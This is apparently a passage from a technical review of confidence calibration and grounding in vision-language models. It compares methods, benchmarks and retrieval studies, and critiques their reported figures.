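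The form of the second term probably explains much of this. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the term's average reward is $0.6 \, C_{norm} - 0.4 \, C_{norm} = 0.2 \, C_{norm}$, which is highest at the greatest possible confidence. If the chance is 40%, the lowest possible confidence is best. The term therefore pushes confidence towards the extremes, whereas RLCR's squared penalty would make 0.6 and 0.4 the best choices. This reward mostly encourages confidence that depends on the image, which is a separate goal from making confidence accurate.

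Du and colleagues then use the model's confidence to choose among its answers. The model answers each question eight times, and each answer gets a vote weighted by its confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, adds votes for the answers it selects and criticises a first attempt so that the smaller model can answer again. Contrastive decoding with a noised image adds one more vote. On Math-Vision, accuracy was 23.0% for the original model, 26.4% with the training alone, 38.0% with the voting system alone and 42.4% with both.

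Most of that gain came from the voting system, and much of the system's contribution came from Gemini. According to the supplement to *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, the trained model with the full system averaged 64.9% over four benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for a plain majority vote. When Qwen2.5-VL 7B replaced Gemini, the average fell to 57.2%. Results on one of the four benchmarks, MMMU, may also overstate the benefit of training, because the 1,936 training questions came from a pool that included MMMU-Pro, a revised version of MMMU.

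### Noise on a single object

Researchers can also use noise to set the confidence that a model is trained to state. In *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added noise only to the object that a question is about. For a question about a steak, one model finds the steak, another traces its outline, and the researchers add noise inside the outline, leaving the plate and table clear.

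They pick a target confidence $c$ between 0% and 100% and set the number of noise steps from it:

$$T_c = T_{max}\left(1 - \frac{c}{100}\right)$$

An untouched steak has a target of 100%, and one with half the maximum number of steps has a target of 50%. The researchers fine-tune the model to state the target when asked how certain it is about an answer. They phrase the question as if another model had given the answer, because asking the model about its own answers inflated the scores.

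A second stage trains the model to prefer the target $c$ to its opposite, $100\% - c$. For a target of 90%, it learns to prefer 90% to 10%. This comparison provides little guidance for targets near 50%, and at exactly 50% the two numbers are the same.

Zhao and colleagues report that stated confidence matched correctness better on POPE and AMBER, and that accuracy held steady or improved. An advantage of the method is that it needs no record of which answers the model gets right. But as a result, the confidence target measures how visible the object is, not how likely the model is to answer correctly. If a model recognises a half-noised steak 95% of the time, a confidence of 50% is far too low. RLCR would correct this because its reward depends on whether the answer is right.

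The noise can also be applied only to objects that are in the image. When a model claims that a photograph contains a fork and there is none, there is no outline to fill with noise. The training examples therefore mainly show how confidence should fall when a real object becomes hard to see, whereas many confident errors concern objects that were never there. The reported gains on POPE suggest that the training still helps somewhat with those errors.

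### Replacing the description, the reasoning or the answer

VL-Calibration's visual confidence is supposed to refer to the model's description of the image. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published tests of whether stated confidence depends on such text at all. They tested Qwen3-VL before and after VL-Calibration training, along with several other methods.

They first replaced one part of a response and left the rest unchanged. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, wrote five alternative descriptions and five alternative lines of reasoning for each question. The researchers then compared the tested model's confidence under different alternatives using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They counted values up to 0.1 as almost no change. The shares below are for the 4B model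 on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Part replaced | Almost no change, untrained | Almost no change, VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Final answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The first row is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers told the second model to write descriptions that were consistent with the image and led to the same answer. If both descriptions are true, confidence should stay the same. Part of the increase after training also comes from how the researchers measure change. The untrained model outputs one confidence score and the trained model outputs two, and the researchers average the change over both. If a new description changes the visual confidence by 0.15 but not the reasoning confidence, the average is 0.075, which counts as almost no change.

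The last row is more troubling because a different answer to the same question should usually have a different chance of being right. VL-Calibration's two scores refer to the description and the reasoning, so there is little reason to expect either to change when only the answer does. But users see the combined score next to the answer and will take it as confidence in that answer.

### Hiding the reasoning from the model

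In a second test, Yang and colleagues left the text in place but blocked the model's attention to it while the model stated its confidence. The model could still attend to the image, the question and the answer. Confidence fell modestly as they blocked more of the text, up to 75%, but rose again when they blocked all of it.

They turned this comparison into a measure called the Trajectory-Grounding Score, where a trajectory is the model's written description, reasoning and answer. The first version, TGS-self, is the average confidence with the text visible minus the average with it hidden. If the averages are 0.80 and 0.82, the score is −0.02.

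The second version, TGS-pair, compares a sound trajectory with one that contains a single error, such as a wrong colour in the description or a wrong step in the arithmetic. A positive score means the model is more confident in the sound trajectory. The researchers built 18,295 such comparisons for each kind of error. The table gives averages over ten of the thirteen benchmarks that VL-Calibration used. The ECE figures come from the VL-Calibration paper, so they are not an independent replication.

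| Model | ECE | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| 4B, VL-Calibration | 0.116 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| 8B, untrained | 0.402 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| 8B, VL-Calibration | 0.081 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

In the 8B model, training cut ECE by four-fifths and TGS-self fell from 0.079 to −0.018, which means the trained model was slightly more confident when it couldn't use its own reasoning. The negative score is only just statistically significant for the 8B model ($p = 0.049$) and not significant for the 4B model ($p = 0.32$), so it is safer to describe the scores as close to zero than as negative.

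However, a model that uses its reasoning can still score near zero. If a model is right half the time, and its reasoning raises its confidence by 0.2 when sound and lowers it by 0.2 when flawed, its TGS-self is zero even though it uses the text very well. A model whose confidence rises with all of its reasoning, including the flawed half, would score higher. Some of the fall in the score after training might therefore mean that flawed reasoning raises the model's confidence less than before.

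TGS-pair avoids this problem because it separates sound text from flawed text, and its results are the best evidence for the criticism. An inserted error lowered the trained 8B model's confidence by only 6.5 points on average, compared with 8.4 before training. Errors in the description had the smallest effect of the three kinds of error. Some of the errors were hard to spot, though. InternVL3.5 8B picked out the flawed version in 72–76% of a sample of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Better test pairs might produce larger scores for every model.

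### Hesitation in the model's own words

The third test used doubts that the model itself wrote. A phrase such as "wait" or "let me recheck" appeared in 22.5% of the untrained 4B model's responses and 57.2% of the trained model's. Yang and colleagues cut each of these responses at two points, just before the phrase and after the sentence that followed it, and measured confidence in the original final answer at each point.

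Confidence changed by at most two points in 78.5% of cases for the untrained model and 49.0% for the trained one, and it did not fall consistently for either. In one example, the untrained model's output contained six hesitations before a wrong answer, with a stated confidence of 9 out of 10.

By this measure, the trained model's confidence changed more often than the untrained model's, which doesn't fit well with the claim that training weakened the link between its confidence and the text. It is also unclear whether confidence should rise or fall after a hesitation. If a model writes "wait, the angle is 40 degrees, not 50" and bases its final answer on 40 degrees, its confidence in that answer should rise. A better test would separate hesitations that led to a correction from those that led to a new mistake.

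### Confidence that follows the image and not the text

The image-removal result and the criticism can both be right, because the experiments behind them changed different things. Xiao and colleagues removed the image, and average confidence fell from 0.834 to 0.218. Yang and colleagues kept the image but changed or hid the text about it, and confidence moved little. A model that judged each question directly from the image, much as BICR's probe does before the answer begins, would produce both results.

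Such a confidence could still help a user who only wants to know whether to trust the answer, because that user doesn't need the number to come from the written reasoning. But it would be a poor guide to whether the description is accurate. If the model writes that a bar in a chart reaches 40 and gives its perception a confidence of 0.9, the 0.9 may mean only that the model usually reads charts like this correctly, and not that it has checked the 40.

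The hand-marked responses don't show whether the model checks its statements against the image. Visual confidence was much lower for wrong descriptions (0.36) than for right ones (0.79), but wrong descriptions probably come more often from difficult images. A model could produce that gap by recognising difficult images, without checking any statements. TGS-pair keeps the image the same and changes one statement, and there the effect was small. It would also help to keep the description and edit one detail in the image, so that a true statement becomes false. If visual confidence then fell, the model would be comparing the description with the image.

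Both studies tested a narrow set of models and questions. *VL-Calibration* covers models of up to 30 billion parameters and mostly uses mathematics, science and logic problems with answers that a program can mark. Yang and colleagues mainly tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL on the same kinds of problem. They also found weak links to the text in a second model, InternVL3.5 8B, but its language model is from the Qwen family too.

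VL-Calibration largely lost its advantage on two broader benchmarks, MM-Vet and GQA. For the 4B model, ECE rose from 0.317 to 0.352 on MM-Vet and from 0.200 to 0.223 on GQA, which asks about everyday photographs. For the 8B model, it fell on both, but only to 0.344 and 0.246. AUROC changed by about one point or less in all four cases. The model seems to have learned to predict its errors on diagram problems, but this helped little in separating its right answers from its wrong ones on ordinary photographs.

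## Grounding answers in retrieved documents and images

A photograph of a stadium doesn't show when the stadium opened, and a photograph of a pill doesn't show which other drugs are dangerous to take with it. Answers to such questions can't be checked against the photograph alone, so many systems search a collection of documents or images and add what they find to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In this setting, an answer is grounded if a source supports it.

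The retrieved sources can be text, images, or both. For chest X-rays, *Knowledge-based learning in Text-RAG and Image-RAG* (2026) compares adding Wikipedia summaries with adding the three most similar X-rays. *Scaling Beyond Context* (2025), a survey of systems that search documents, describes some that retrieve each page as an image and others that combine the image with the page's extracted text. Research on such systems mostly measures accuracy and rarely measures calibration directly.

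### A correct citation for the wrong stadium

Suppose a user uploads an old photograph of Veterans Stadium in Philadelphia and asks when it opened. The system has to recognise the stadium, retrieve passages about it, judge which are relevant, write an answer and cite its source. If the model mistakes the building for Three Rivers Stadium in Pittsburgh, another round stadium of the same period, every later step can still work correctly. The search finds an article about Three Rivers Stadium, and the model answers "1970" instead of 1971, with a link to the sentence that gives the Pittsburgh stadium's opening date. A user who follows the link will see the date confirmed, so the citation may make the error more convincing.

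*Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) shows a real system making this kind of mistake. The system had Veterans Stadium among its search results but chose a passage about something else.

Recognition seems to be the weakest step. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) tested four recent models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B, on 1,257 questions that identify their subject only through an image. Most errors came from misrecognising the subject, and the models answered most of these questions correctly when given its name. The models relied on their own knowledge, but searching for information about the subject also requires the right name. In *Ground Then Rank* (2026), which does use retrieval, most of the published error cases also begin with a wrong identification.

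A model can answer wrongly even when it retrieves the right text. *Learning to Search* (2026) describes a case where the retrieved text contained the correct value, but the model misunderstood the question and picked a different one. Retrieval can also reduce overall accuracy. On *CrossModalQA* (2026), which requires combining several articles and images, every retrieval system tested did worse than GPT-4o answering from memory.

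A confidence score that leaves out recognition errors can be far too high. If a system recognises the subject 70% of the time and completes the later steps correctly in 95% of those cases, about 67% of its answers are right, not counting any that are right by luck after a recognition error. A score based only on the later steps would be about 0.95.

### Four ways to score support

One way to check an answer against a retrieved document is to test entailment, meaning whether the document implies the claim. Given an article about Three Rivers Stadium, a language model trained for this would correctly accept "Three Rivers Stadium opened in 1970". But a user asking about a photograph needs to know whether the stadium in it opened in 1970, and the article alone can't establish which stadium the photograph shows. Testing entailment also misses errors in the source.

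Agreement among sources can reveal some of those errors. Suppose three sources each give the right date 80% of the time and there are only two possible dates. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the date is right with probability

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} \approx 0.98$$

If two of the sources copied the third, the probability is still 0.80. Agreement among sources also can't correct a misidentification. If a model mistakes another stadium for Three Rivers Stadium, its search may return several accurate articles that all give the year 1970. This measure seems untested in vision-language models.

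Retrieval scores take almost no extra computation, because the system already measures how closely each passage or picture matches the query. But *Beyond Visual Similarity* (2026) points out that images that look alike don't always show the same subject. Two different round stadiums may look more alike than two views of the same one. Text matching has a similar weakness. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave models passages that matched the question but had nothing to do with the image. The models followed a passage more often when it matched the question more closely.

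The last option is to remove the source and see how much the answer's probability changes. If an article about the wrong stadium raises the probability of "1970" from 0.05 to 0.95, the answer depends on the article, but an article about the right stadium would produce just as large a change. A small change is also ambiguous, because the model may have already known the answer or ignored the source.

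None of these scores measures whether the article is about what the user's photograph shows. A second vision model could help by comparing the photograph with pictures from the article.

### Measuring confidence with retrieved text

*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) tests confidence scores for answers based on both an image and a retrieved passage. The experiments used LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen3-VL 4B, with 2,000 test questions from each of two datasets, E-VQA and InfoSeek. Three search methods supplied one Wikipedia passage per question.

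The paper's own method, LeMUQ, computes the probability of each token in the answer four times: with the full input, without the image, without the passage, and without either. A small language model, trained on labeled examples, scores the answer using these probabilities and the question, passage and answer. LARS, the earlier method it builds on, uses only the question, the answer and the ordinary token probabilities. The table gives the average AUROC over the 12 combinations of model, question set and search method.

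| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image perturbation | change in the answer's probabilities with a black image | 0.369 |
| P(True) | the model's judgement of its own answer | 0.653 |
| Entropy | ten sampled answers | 0.752 |
| LARS, fine-tuned | question, answer and token probabilities | 0.843 |
| LeMUQ | also the passage and the probabilities with inputs removed | 0.880 |

The black-image test did worse than chance in all 12 combinations, so answers that depended more on the image were more often wrong. This is probably because many right answers came from the passage, and blacking out the image hardly affects an answer copied from text. Adding retrieval to a system that uses such a test could therefore make the test misleading.

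It is less clear why LeMUQ did best. Leaving out the probabilities computed without the passage lowered its AUROC only from 0.880 to 0.873, and leaving out those computed without the image lowered it to 0.878. The remaining probabilities may have made up for the loss, but LeMUQ also reads the passage, which may explain its advantage. Testing a version that reads the passage but uses only the ordinary probabilities would distinguish between these explanations.

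Binz and colleagues also counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the reference, and accuracy was 10–17%. A trained scorer could therefore do well partly by learning which answers tend to match the expected wording. When they trained LeMUQ on InfoSeek and tested it on E-VQA, its AUROC for LLaVA was 0.65–0.72, compared with 0.72–0.80 for entropy, which needs no training. For Qwen, LeMUQ still beat entropy.

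The next table gives a rough comparison, from the same study, of the AUROC of LARS with and without retrieval, before any fine-tuning on these questions.

| Model and questions | No passage | Retrieved passage | Correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, E-VQA | 0.745 | 0.687–0.709 | 0.674 |
| LLaVA-1.5, InfoSeek | 0.773 | 0.752–0.762 | 0.690 |
| Qwen3-VL, E-VQA | 0.709 | 0.607–0.767 | 0.629 |
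| Qwen3-VL, InfoSeek | 0.751 | 0.765–0.825 | 0.772 |

In three of the four rows, the score separated right answers from wrong ones less well with the correct passage than with no passage. The fine-tuned versions of LARS showed the same pattern in all 12 comparisons. This may be because a model gives high probability to anything it copies from a passage, including the wrong date. However, a passage also changes which answers are right. If it corrects the obvious errors, the remaining ones may be harder to detect, and AUROC can fall even though the user sees fewer errors.

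Binz and colleagues don't report ECE, so their results don't show whether retrieval raises confidence more than accuracy. *NOVA* (2026) uses ECE and AUROC to study stated confidence with noisy retrieval, but only in text systems.

### Answering when the source is insufficient

Some evidence from text-only models suggests that retrieval can encourage unjustified answers. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer to the question. Unlike entailment, sufficiency can be judged without a proposed answer. A passage can also be sufficient when it is false, for example when it gives the wrong date.

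The study found that models declined to answer less often when given retrieved text. The share of questions declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Part of this drop is desirable, because the figures include cases where the text contained the answer. But when the text was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. They were also right on 35–62% of such questions, so a system that declined whenever the text was insufficient would lose many right answers.

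Joren and colleagues combined a sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. This raised accuracy on the questions the model answered by up to 10%, but the label didn't help Gemma 27B on one difficult question set.

The comparison of how often models decline to answer with and without retrieval doesn't seem to have been repeated with images. *VisRAG2.0* (2025) comes close, because it sorts retrieved images into sufficient and insufficient context and expects the model to decline when they are insufficient. *WikiSeeker* (2026) trains a model on 38,000 examples to judge whether retrieved text is adequate, but has it answer from its own knowledge when the text is inadequate. For questions about images, the definition of sufficiency would also have to cover recognizing what the image shows. The article on Three Rivers Stadium is sufficient for a question that names the stadium, but a question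 about "the building in the photograph" also requires identifying the building.

### RULE and other patients' reports

*RULE* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an early medical study, shows how retrieval can correct some answers and spoil others. LLaVA-Med 1.5 answered yes/no questions about chest X-rays and eye images. The system retrieved reports written for similar images, which may be entirely accurate about another patient but wrong about the scan in question.

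The researchers attributed an error to over-reliance on retrieval if the model had been right without the reports and was wrong with them. (Some of these answers may have changed only because the prompt was longer.)

| Images | Accuracy without reports | Accuracy with reports | Errors from over-reliance | Accuracy with RULE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU-Xray | 75.5% | 77.2% | 47.4% | 87.8% |
| Harvard-FairVLMed | 63.0% | 66.2% | 47.4% | 87.1% |
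| MIMIC-CXR | 75.8% | 67.4% | 58.7% | 83.9% |

Many answers changed even though accuracy changed little. If all the figures for MIMIC-CXR come from the same run, the reports turned right answers into wrong ones on about 19% of the questions and corrected wrong answers on about 11%. On IU-Xray, they made about 11% of the answers wrong and corrected about 12%.

RULE first uses a statistical test to choose how many reports to retrieve, so that the average error rate stays below a set limit. Xia and colleagues call this "calibrated selection", but it doesn't produce a confidence score for each answer. They then fine-tune the model on cases where retrieval made a correct answer wrong, training it to prefer the original answer.

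RULE's improvement on MIMIC-CXR is less impressive than it looks in the table, because LLaVA-Med scored 82.5% there by choosing the most probable token at each step, only 1.4 points below the full method. RULE led this baseline by 9–11 points on the other two collections. *MMed-RAG* (2024), a later medical system, keeps RULE's adjustable number of reports and its fine-tuning, and adapts retrieval to the type of medical image.

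### When the text contradicts the image

In *Words or Vision*, Deng and colleagues tested models on questions answerable from an image. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one correct and one false description, and the researchers warned the models that the text might contain errors. The table shows results for four of the ten models on VQAv2's photographs. The last column counts only questions where the image and the text led to different answers and the model gave one of the two.

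| Model | Accuracy with the image only | Accuracy with false text added | Chose the text's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

Qwen's accuracy fell by almost 35 points even though it gave the image's answer more often than the text's. It must often have given a third answer, or worded one of the two differently and so failed the researchers' exact-match test.

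Telling models to focus on the image helped only slightly. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy with false text from 28.7% to 71.3%, but lowered its accuracy with correct text from 92.3% to 87.6%. This drop matters for retrieval, where the correct answer often appears only in the text.

Newer models can also be argued out of correct answers. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, selected 920 questions that all 11 of their models answered correctly, then sent each model a message arguing for a wrong answer. Average accuracy fell to 51.7%, ranging from 16.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 84.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the messages, which may have affected its score. GPT-4o kept 86.3% of its right answers when the message included a claim of expertise but only 26.4% when it was merely insistent. The messages were sent as user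 messages, so the drop in accuracy may reflect deference to the user more than trust in written sources.

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that models may resolve a conflict differently when the same evidence appears as an image of text rather than as ordinary text.

Following the text isn't always a mistake, because a clear document should outweigh a very blurred image. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, therefore compared four small open models with an ideal observer that combines independent evidence by Bayes' rule. Let $LO$ be the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to the document's claim over the image's answer. With image $I$, document $T$ and neither $\varnothing$, the ideal observer satisfies

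$$LO(I,T) - LO(\varnothing) = [LO(I) - LO(\varnothing)] + [LO(T) - LO(\varnothing)]$$

Suppose a photograph shows a red bus and a document calls it blue. Without evidence, the model rates the two colors equally likely, so $LO(\varnothing)$ is 0. If the image alone gives −3 (about 20 to 1 for red) and the document alone gives +2 (about 7 to 1 for blue), the sum is −1, and the model should give "red" a probability of about 73%. If it gives "blue" the higher probability, it has put too much weight on the document relative to its own reading of the image.

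The researchers estimated how much weight each model gives to the two kinds of evidence. A ratio above 1 in the table means the model gives too much relative weight to the text.

| Model | Text weight / image weight | Right answers changed to the document's false claim | ECE under difficult conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 0.68 | 34.8% | 0.21 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.94 | 47.9% | 0.16 |
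| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 1.23 | 62.3% | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-Interleave 0.5B | 1.32 | 71.4% | 0.20 |

Qwen2-VL weighed its evidence almost evenly but still changed nearly half of its right answers. The ideal-observer test takes the model's trust in the document as given. If a model trusts a false document too much when shown it alone, it can combine the evidence correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

Some answers match the text even though the model isn't following it. Basavaraj and Chandel also reversed each conflict, for example by pairing a blue bus with a document that calls it red. In 28–41% of the pairs, the model gave the same answer both times, such as "red" for both buses, so its answer matched the image once and the text once.

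The ECE figures show poor calibration, but they combine blurred images, misleading documents and direct conflicts, so they don't isolate the effect of retrieval. The researchers also tried a simple check that compares the answers with and without retrieved text. It raised accuracy when documents were misleading, but the model answered fewer questions. Falling back on the image failed when the image was badly degraded. The check would also miss the stadium error if the model made the same wrong identification both times and already knew when Three Rivers Stadium opened.

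## Whether grounding reduces confident errors in use

A better confidence score makes errors rarer only if the system, or the person using it, does something different when the score is low. If training lowers a model's confidence in a wrong diagnosis from 0.95 to 0.60 but the system shows the diagnosis anyway, the patient still gets the wrong diagnosis.

A developer can use grounding to make a model point to its evidence, decline questions when the evidence is weak, or correct its answers. Most studies of these uses report accuracy or the average hallucination rate, and either can improve while confident errors stay as common as before. For example, a system that rechecks only its low-confidence answers may get many more questions right without changing any answer it gave with 90% confidence.

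### Training models to point

It seems reasonable that a model trained to draw a box around each object it mentions would mention fewer objects that aren't there. The developers of several models suggested this in 2023, based mostly on yes/no questions. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš tested the claim in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) by training models that differed only in whether their training included boxes.

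They trained the models on two exercises. In one, the model reads a description of part of an image and writes the coordinates of a box around that part, or reads the coordinates and writes the description. In the other, it writes a caption with a box for each object. They added about 790,000 such examples to a training set of captions and questions, and repeated the experiment with three language models. The models did learn to locate things. After training on both exercises, the version built on Vicuna 7B placed its box correctly for 74% of the descriptions in a standard test.

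Their captions hardly improved. The table gives the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated, then the share of objects in the image that the caption mentioned. The images come from Objects365, which the models had not seen in training.

| Language model | Trained without boxes | Trained with boxes | Trained with boxes and told to write them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5%, 27.7% | 12.5%, 28.2% | 12.5%, 24.5% |
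| Phi-3-mini | 13.0%, 29.2% | 12.3%, 28.8% | 11.8%, 25.7% |
| Vicuna 7B | 12.4%, 27.4% | 12.6%, 26.3% | 11.5%, 22.9% |

Only Llama 3 hallucinated noticeably less after grounding training. Prompting the models to include bounding boxes in their captions slightly reduced hallucination in two of them, but the captions also covered fewer objects, which may explain part of the gain. On COCO, whose images are in most vision-language models' training data, only 3–5% of the mentioned objects were hallucinated. Testing on familiar images can therefore greatly understate how often a model hallucinates.

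POPE's yes/no questions gave less stable results. For Llama 3 and objects outside COCO's 80 categories, training with boxes lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 67.6% when the absent objects were random, but raised it from 58.2% to 61.3% when they were chosen to seem plausible. The training probably made the model answer "no" more often, which would help with plausible absent objects and hurt with objects that are present. The questions about plausible objects alone would suggest that boxes reduce hallucination, but hallucination in captions changed little.

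A model can also draw a box for something it has made up. When Vicuna described a painting of a vase and oranges, it mentioned a woman who wasn't there and gave her a box. In another caption it put a box around a rhinoceros and called it an elephant.

Geigle and colleagues trained small models on fairly little data, and they accept that a benefit might appear with more data. They measured average hallucination, not confidence, and didn't show scores to users, so their results don't show whether boxes would help a person notice the remaining errors.

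Some newer models crop or enlarge part of the image before they answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which work with the image while they reason, were the best calibrated models in Xuan and colleagues' comparison. However, they differ from the other models in too many ways to attribute their better calibration to zooming. SAVOR, a 2026 method for correcting answers, allows a better test because its developers also ran it without the zoom.

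### Boxes and clicks on the wrong object

A box is easy to check if the user knows what the object looks like, but it is less helpful when it neatly surrounds a similar object. Cui and colleagues, who used hidden states to find suspicious boxes, measured how often this happens by giving six open models 1,200 descriptions of objects in photographs. Depending on the model, 28–48% of the wrong boxes barely overlapped the intended object or missed it entirely, and 73% of these lay on another labelled object.

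The average probability that the models assigned to a box's coordinate tokens only weakly separated right boxes from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.61–0.67. A person who reviewed the fifth of the boxes with the lowest average probability would find 31% of the boxes drawn around the wrong object, compared with 20% if they reviewed a random fifth.

Repeating the question also fails to reveal many errors. In a separate set of descriptions, four Qwen models kept 21–48% of their wrong boxes through seven repeats, which included shifted images, added noise and resampled answers. LLaVA-Med similarly repeated "lung", but the Qwen models also gave a location that seemed to confirm their answer.

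A second vision model didn't solve the problem either. On three of the models, Cui and colleagues compared the box the model wrote with one from a separate object detector. Adding the disagreement between the two boxes to an existing error score didn't detectably help find wrong-object boxes. With their own signal, they found more of these boxes but hardly more errors overall. After a simulated review of the most suspicious fifth of boxes, an average of 10.5% of the rest were still wrong, about the same as without their signal.

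Some of these errors may be mistakes by the people who labelled the images. In two image sets that other researchers had rechecked, about a third of the apparent wrong-object errors involved faulty labels.

A wrong location does more harm when software acts on it. Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, studied models that read a screenshot and an instruction and output the point to click. A click on the wrong button could approve a payment. Their method asks the model for ten clicks and groups them into regions of the screen. With $\hat{p}_i$ as the share of the total score that region $i$ receives, the main part of the uncertainty score is

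$$U = 1 - \sum_{i} \hat{p}_i^2$$

$U$ is 0 if one region gets everything and 0.5 if two regions get half each. The full score also includes the entropy of the shares and the gap between the two leading regions.

The full score separated right clicks from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.63–0.82 on six models, and it beat token probability on all four models that provided it. However, the score measures agreement between samples, comparing positions instead of words, so ten clicks on the same wrong button would receive a high confidence score.

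### Coverage and error when a system declines

A system that may decline questions has to balance coverage against the error rate among the answers it gives. Let $g_i$ be 1 if the system answers question $i$ and 0 if it declines, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For $n$ questions,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{\sum_i g_i (1 - a_i)}{\sum_i g_i}$$

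Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and 600 of its answers pass a confidence threshold. Of these, 90 are wrong. A grounding check then rejects 60 of the wrong answers and 50 of the right ones.

| | Threshold alone | Threshold and grounding check |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers | 600 | 490 |
| Right | 510 | 460 |
| Wrong | 90 | 30 |
| Error | 15% | 6.1% |
| Coverage | 60% | 49% |

The check removes two-thirds of the confident errors, but it also rejects 50 right answers. A fair test would also compare it with a stricter confidence threshold, which needs no extra computation. If a stricter threshold also accepted 490 answers and 50 of them were wrong, its error rate would be 10.2%, and only the further drop to 6.1% could be attributed to the check.

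Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, proposed a score that gives 1 point for a right answer, nothing for a declined question and a penalty of $c$ for a wrong answer. Leaving out their partial credit for partly right answers, it is

$$\Phi_c = \frac{\text{right answers} - c \times \text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions}}$$

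The check in the example raises the score only from 0.42 to 0.43 with $c = 1$, but from −0.39 to 0.16 with $c = 10$. The check breaks even when $60c = 50$, so it is worth using if a wrong answer does at least five-sixths as much harm as a right one does good.

### Early results on declining

Whitehead and colleagues applied these measures to four models that answered questions about photographs. The best, CLIP-ViL, was right about 70% of the time. When it used its own probabilities to choose which questions to answer, it could answer only 6.8% of them while keeping its error rate at 1%. They then trained a small network, the selector, which used the model's representations of the image, question and answer to predict whether each answer was right. This raised coverage to 15.6%, compared with 65.7% for a perfect selector.

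The selector helped much less at a looser error limit of 10%, where coverage rose only from 54.0% to 55.8%. Better confidence scores may therefore matter most where errors are very harmful, although a system also declines most questions in those settings.

Some of the gain came from information in the image. In a test on separate questions with a 1% error limit, a selector that received only the answer probabilities had 5.1% coverage. Adding the question raised coverage to 9.0%, while adding image features that depend on the question raised it to 12.3%. This is evidence that a link to the image helps identify confident errors, though the features could also help by showing which images are difficult.

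The study counted errors among accepted answers, which is close to what a user would experience. Whitehead and colleagues had in mind people with visual impairments, who often can't check an answer themselves, but the experiments applied the thresholds automatically and didn't show people the scores. The models tested also predate the current generation of vision-language models.

Whitehead and colleagues found that thresholds chosen on one part of a set of questions worked fairly well on another part. But *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) warns that a threshold set for a certain error rate doesn't carry over to questions unlike those used to choose it.

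Hallucination-aware calibration and BICR's training with black images would both fit into a system that declines questions when its confidence is below a threshold. BICR's black-image loss helped most at fairly high confidence, where a developer might well set that threshold. The developer would still have to decide what happens to the declined questions.

### Looking for more evidence before declining

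A strict confidence threshold rejects many right answers. *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReCoVERR, a method meant to recover some of them. When the vision-language model isn't confident enough, ReCoVERR looks for more evidence in the image.

For example, BLIP2 answered with low confidence that a floor had tiles of two colours. When asked which colours, it confidently answered "red and white". The second answer implies the first, so the system could accept "two" instead of declining to answer.

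ReCoVERR starts with an object detector and descriptions of image regions. GPT-3.5 then writes further questions, which the vision-language model answers. The system keeps an answer as evidence if it is relevant and the model is confident enough in it (at least 90% when the user tolerates 10% errors). To test relevance, a language model estimates how likely the original answer is if the new statement is true and if it is false, and the two estimates must differ by at least a set amount. If the collected evidence implies the original answer strongly enough, the system gives that answer.

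The next table shows results with a 10% error limit on A-OKVQA, whose questions require general knowledge as well as the image. The last column is calculated from the published coverage and error rates.

| Model | Coverage, before → after | Error, before → after | Error among the added answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 3.8% → 26.0% | 6.1% → 14.3% | about 16% |
| InstructBLIP | 25.1% → 33.5% | 9.3% → 10.9% | about 16% |
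| LLaVA-1.5 | 25.1% → 45.4% | 8.2% → 11.3% | about 15% |

Coverage rose considerably, but every model exceeded the error limit, including the recalibrated versions of BLIP2 and InstructBLIP. This conflicts with the paper's claim that the method lets the system answer more questions without becoming less accurate. When the limit was 20%, only the original BLIP2 exceeded it.

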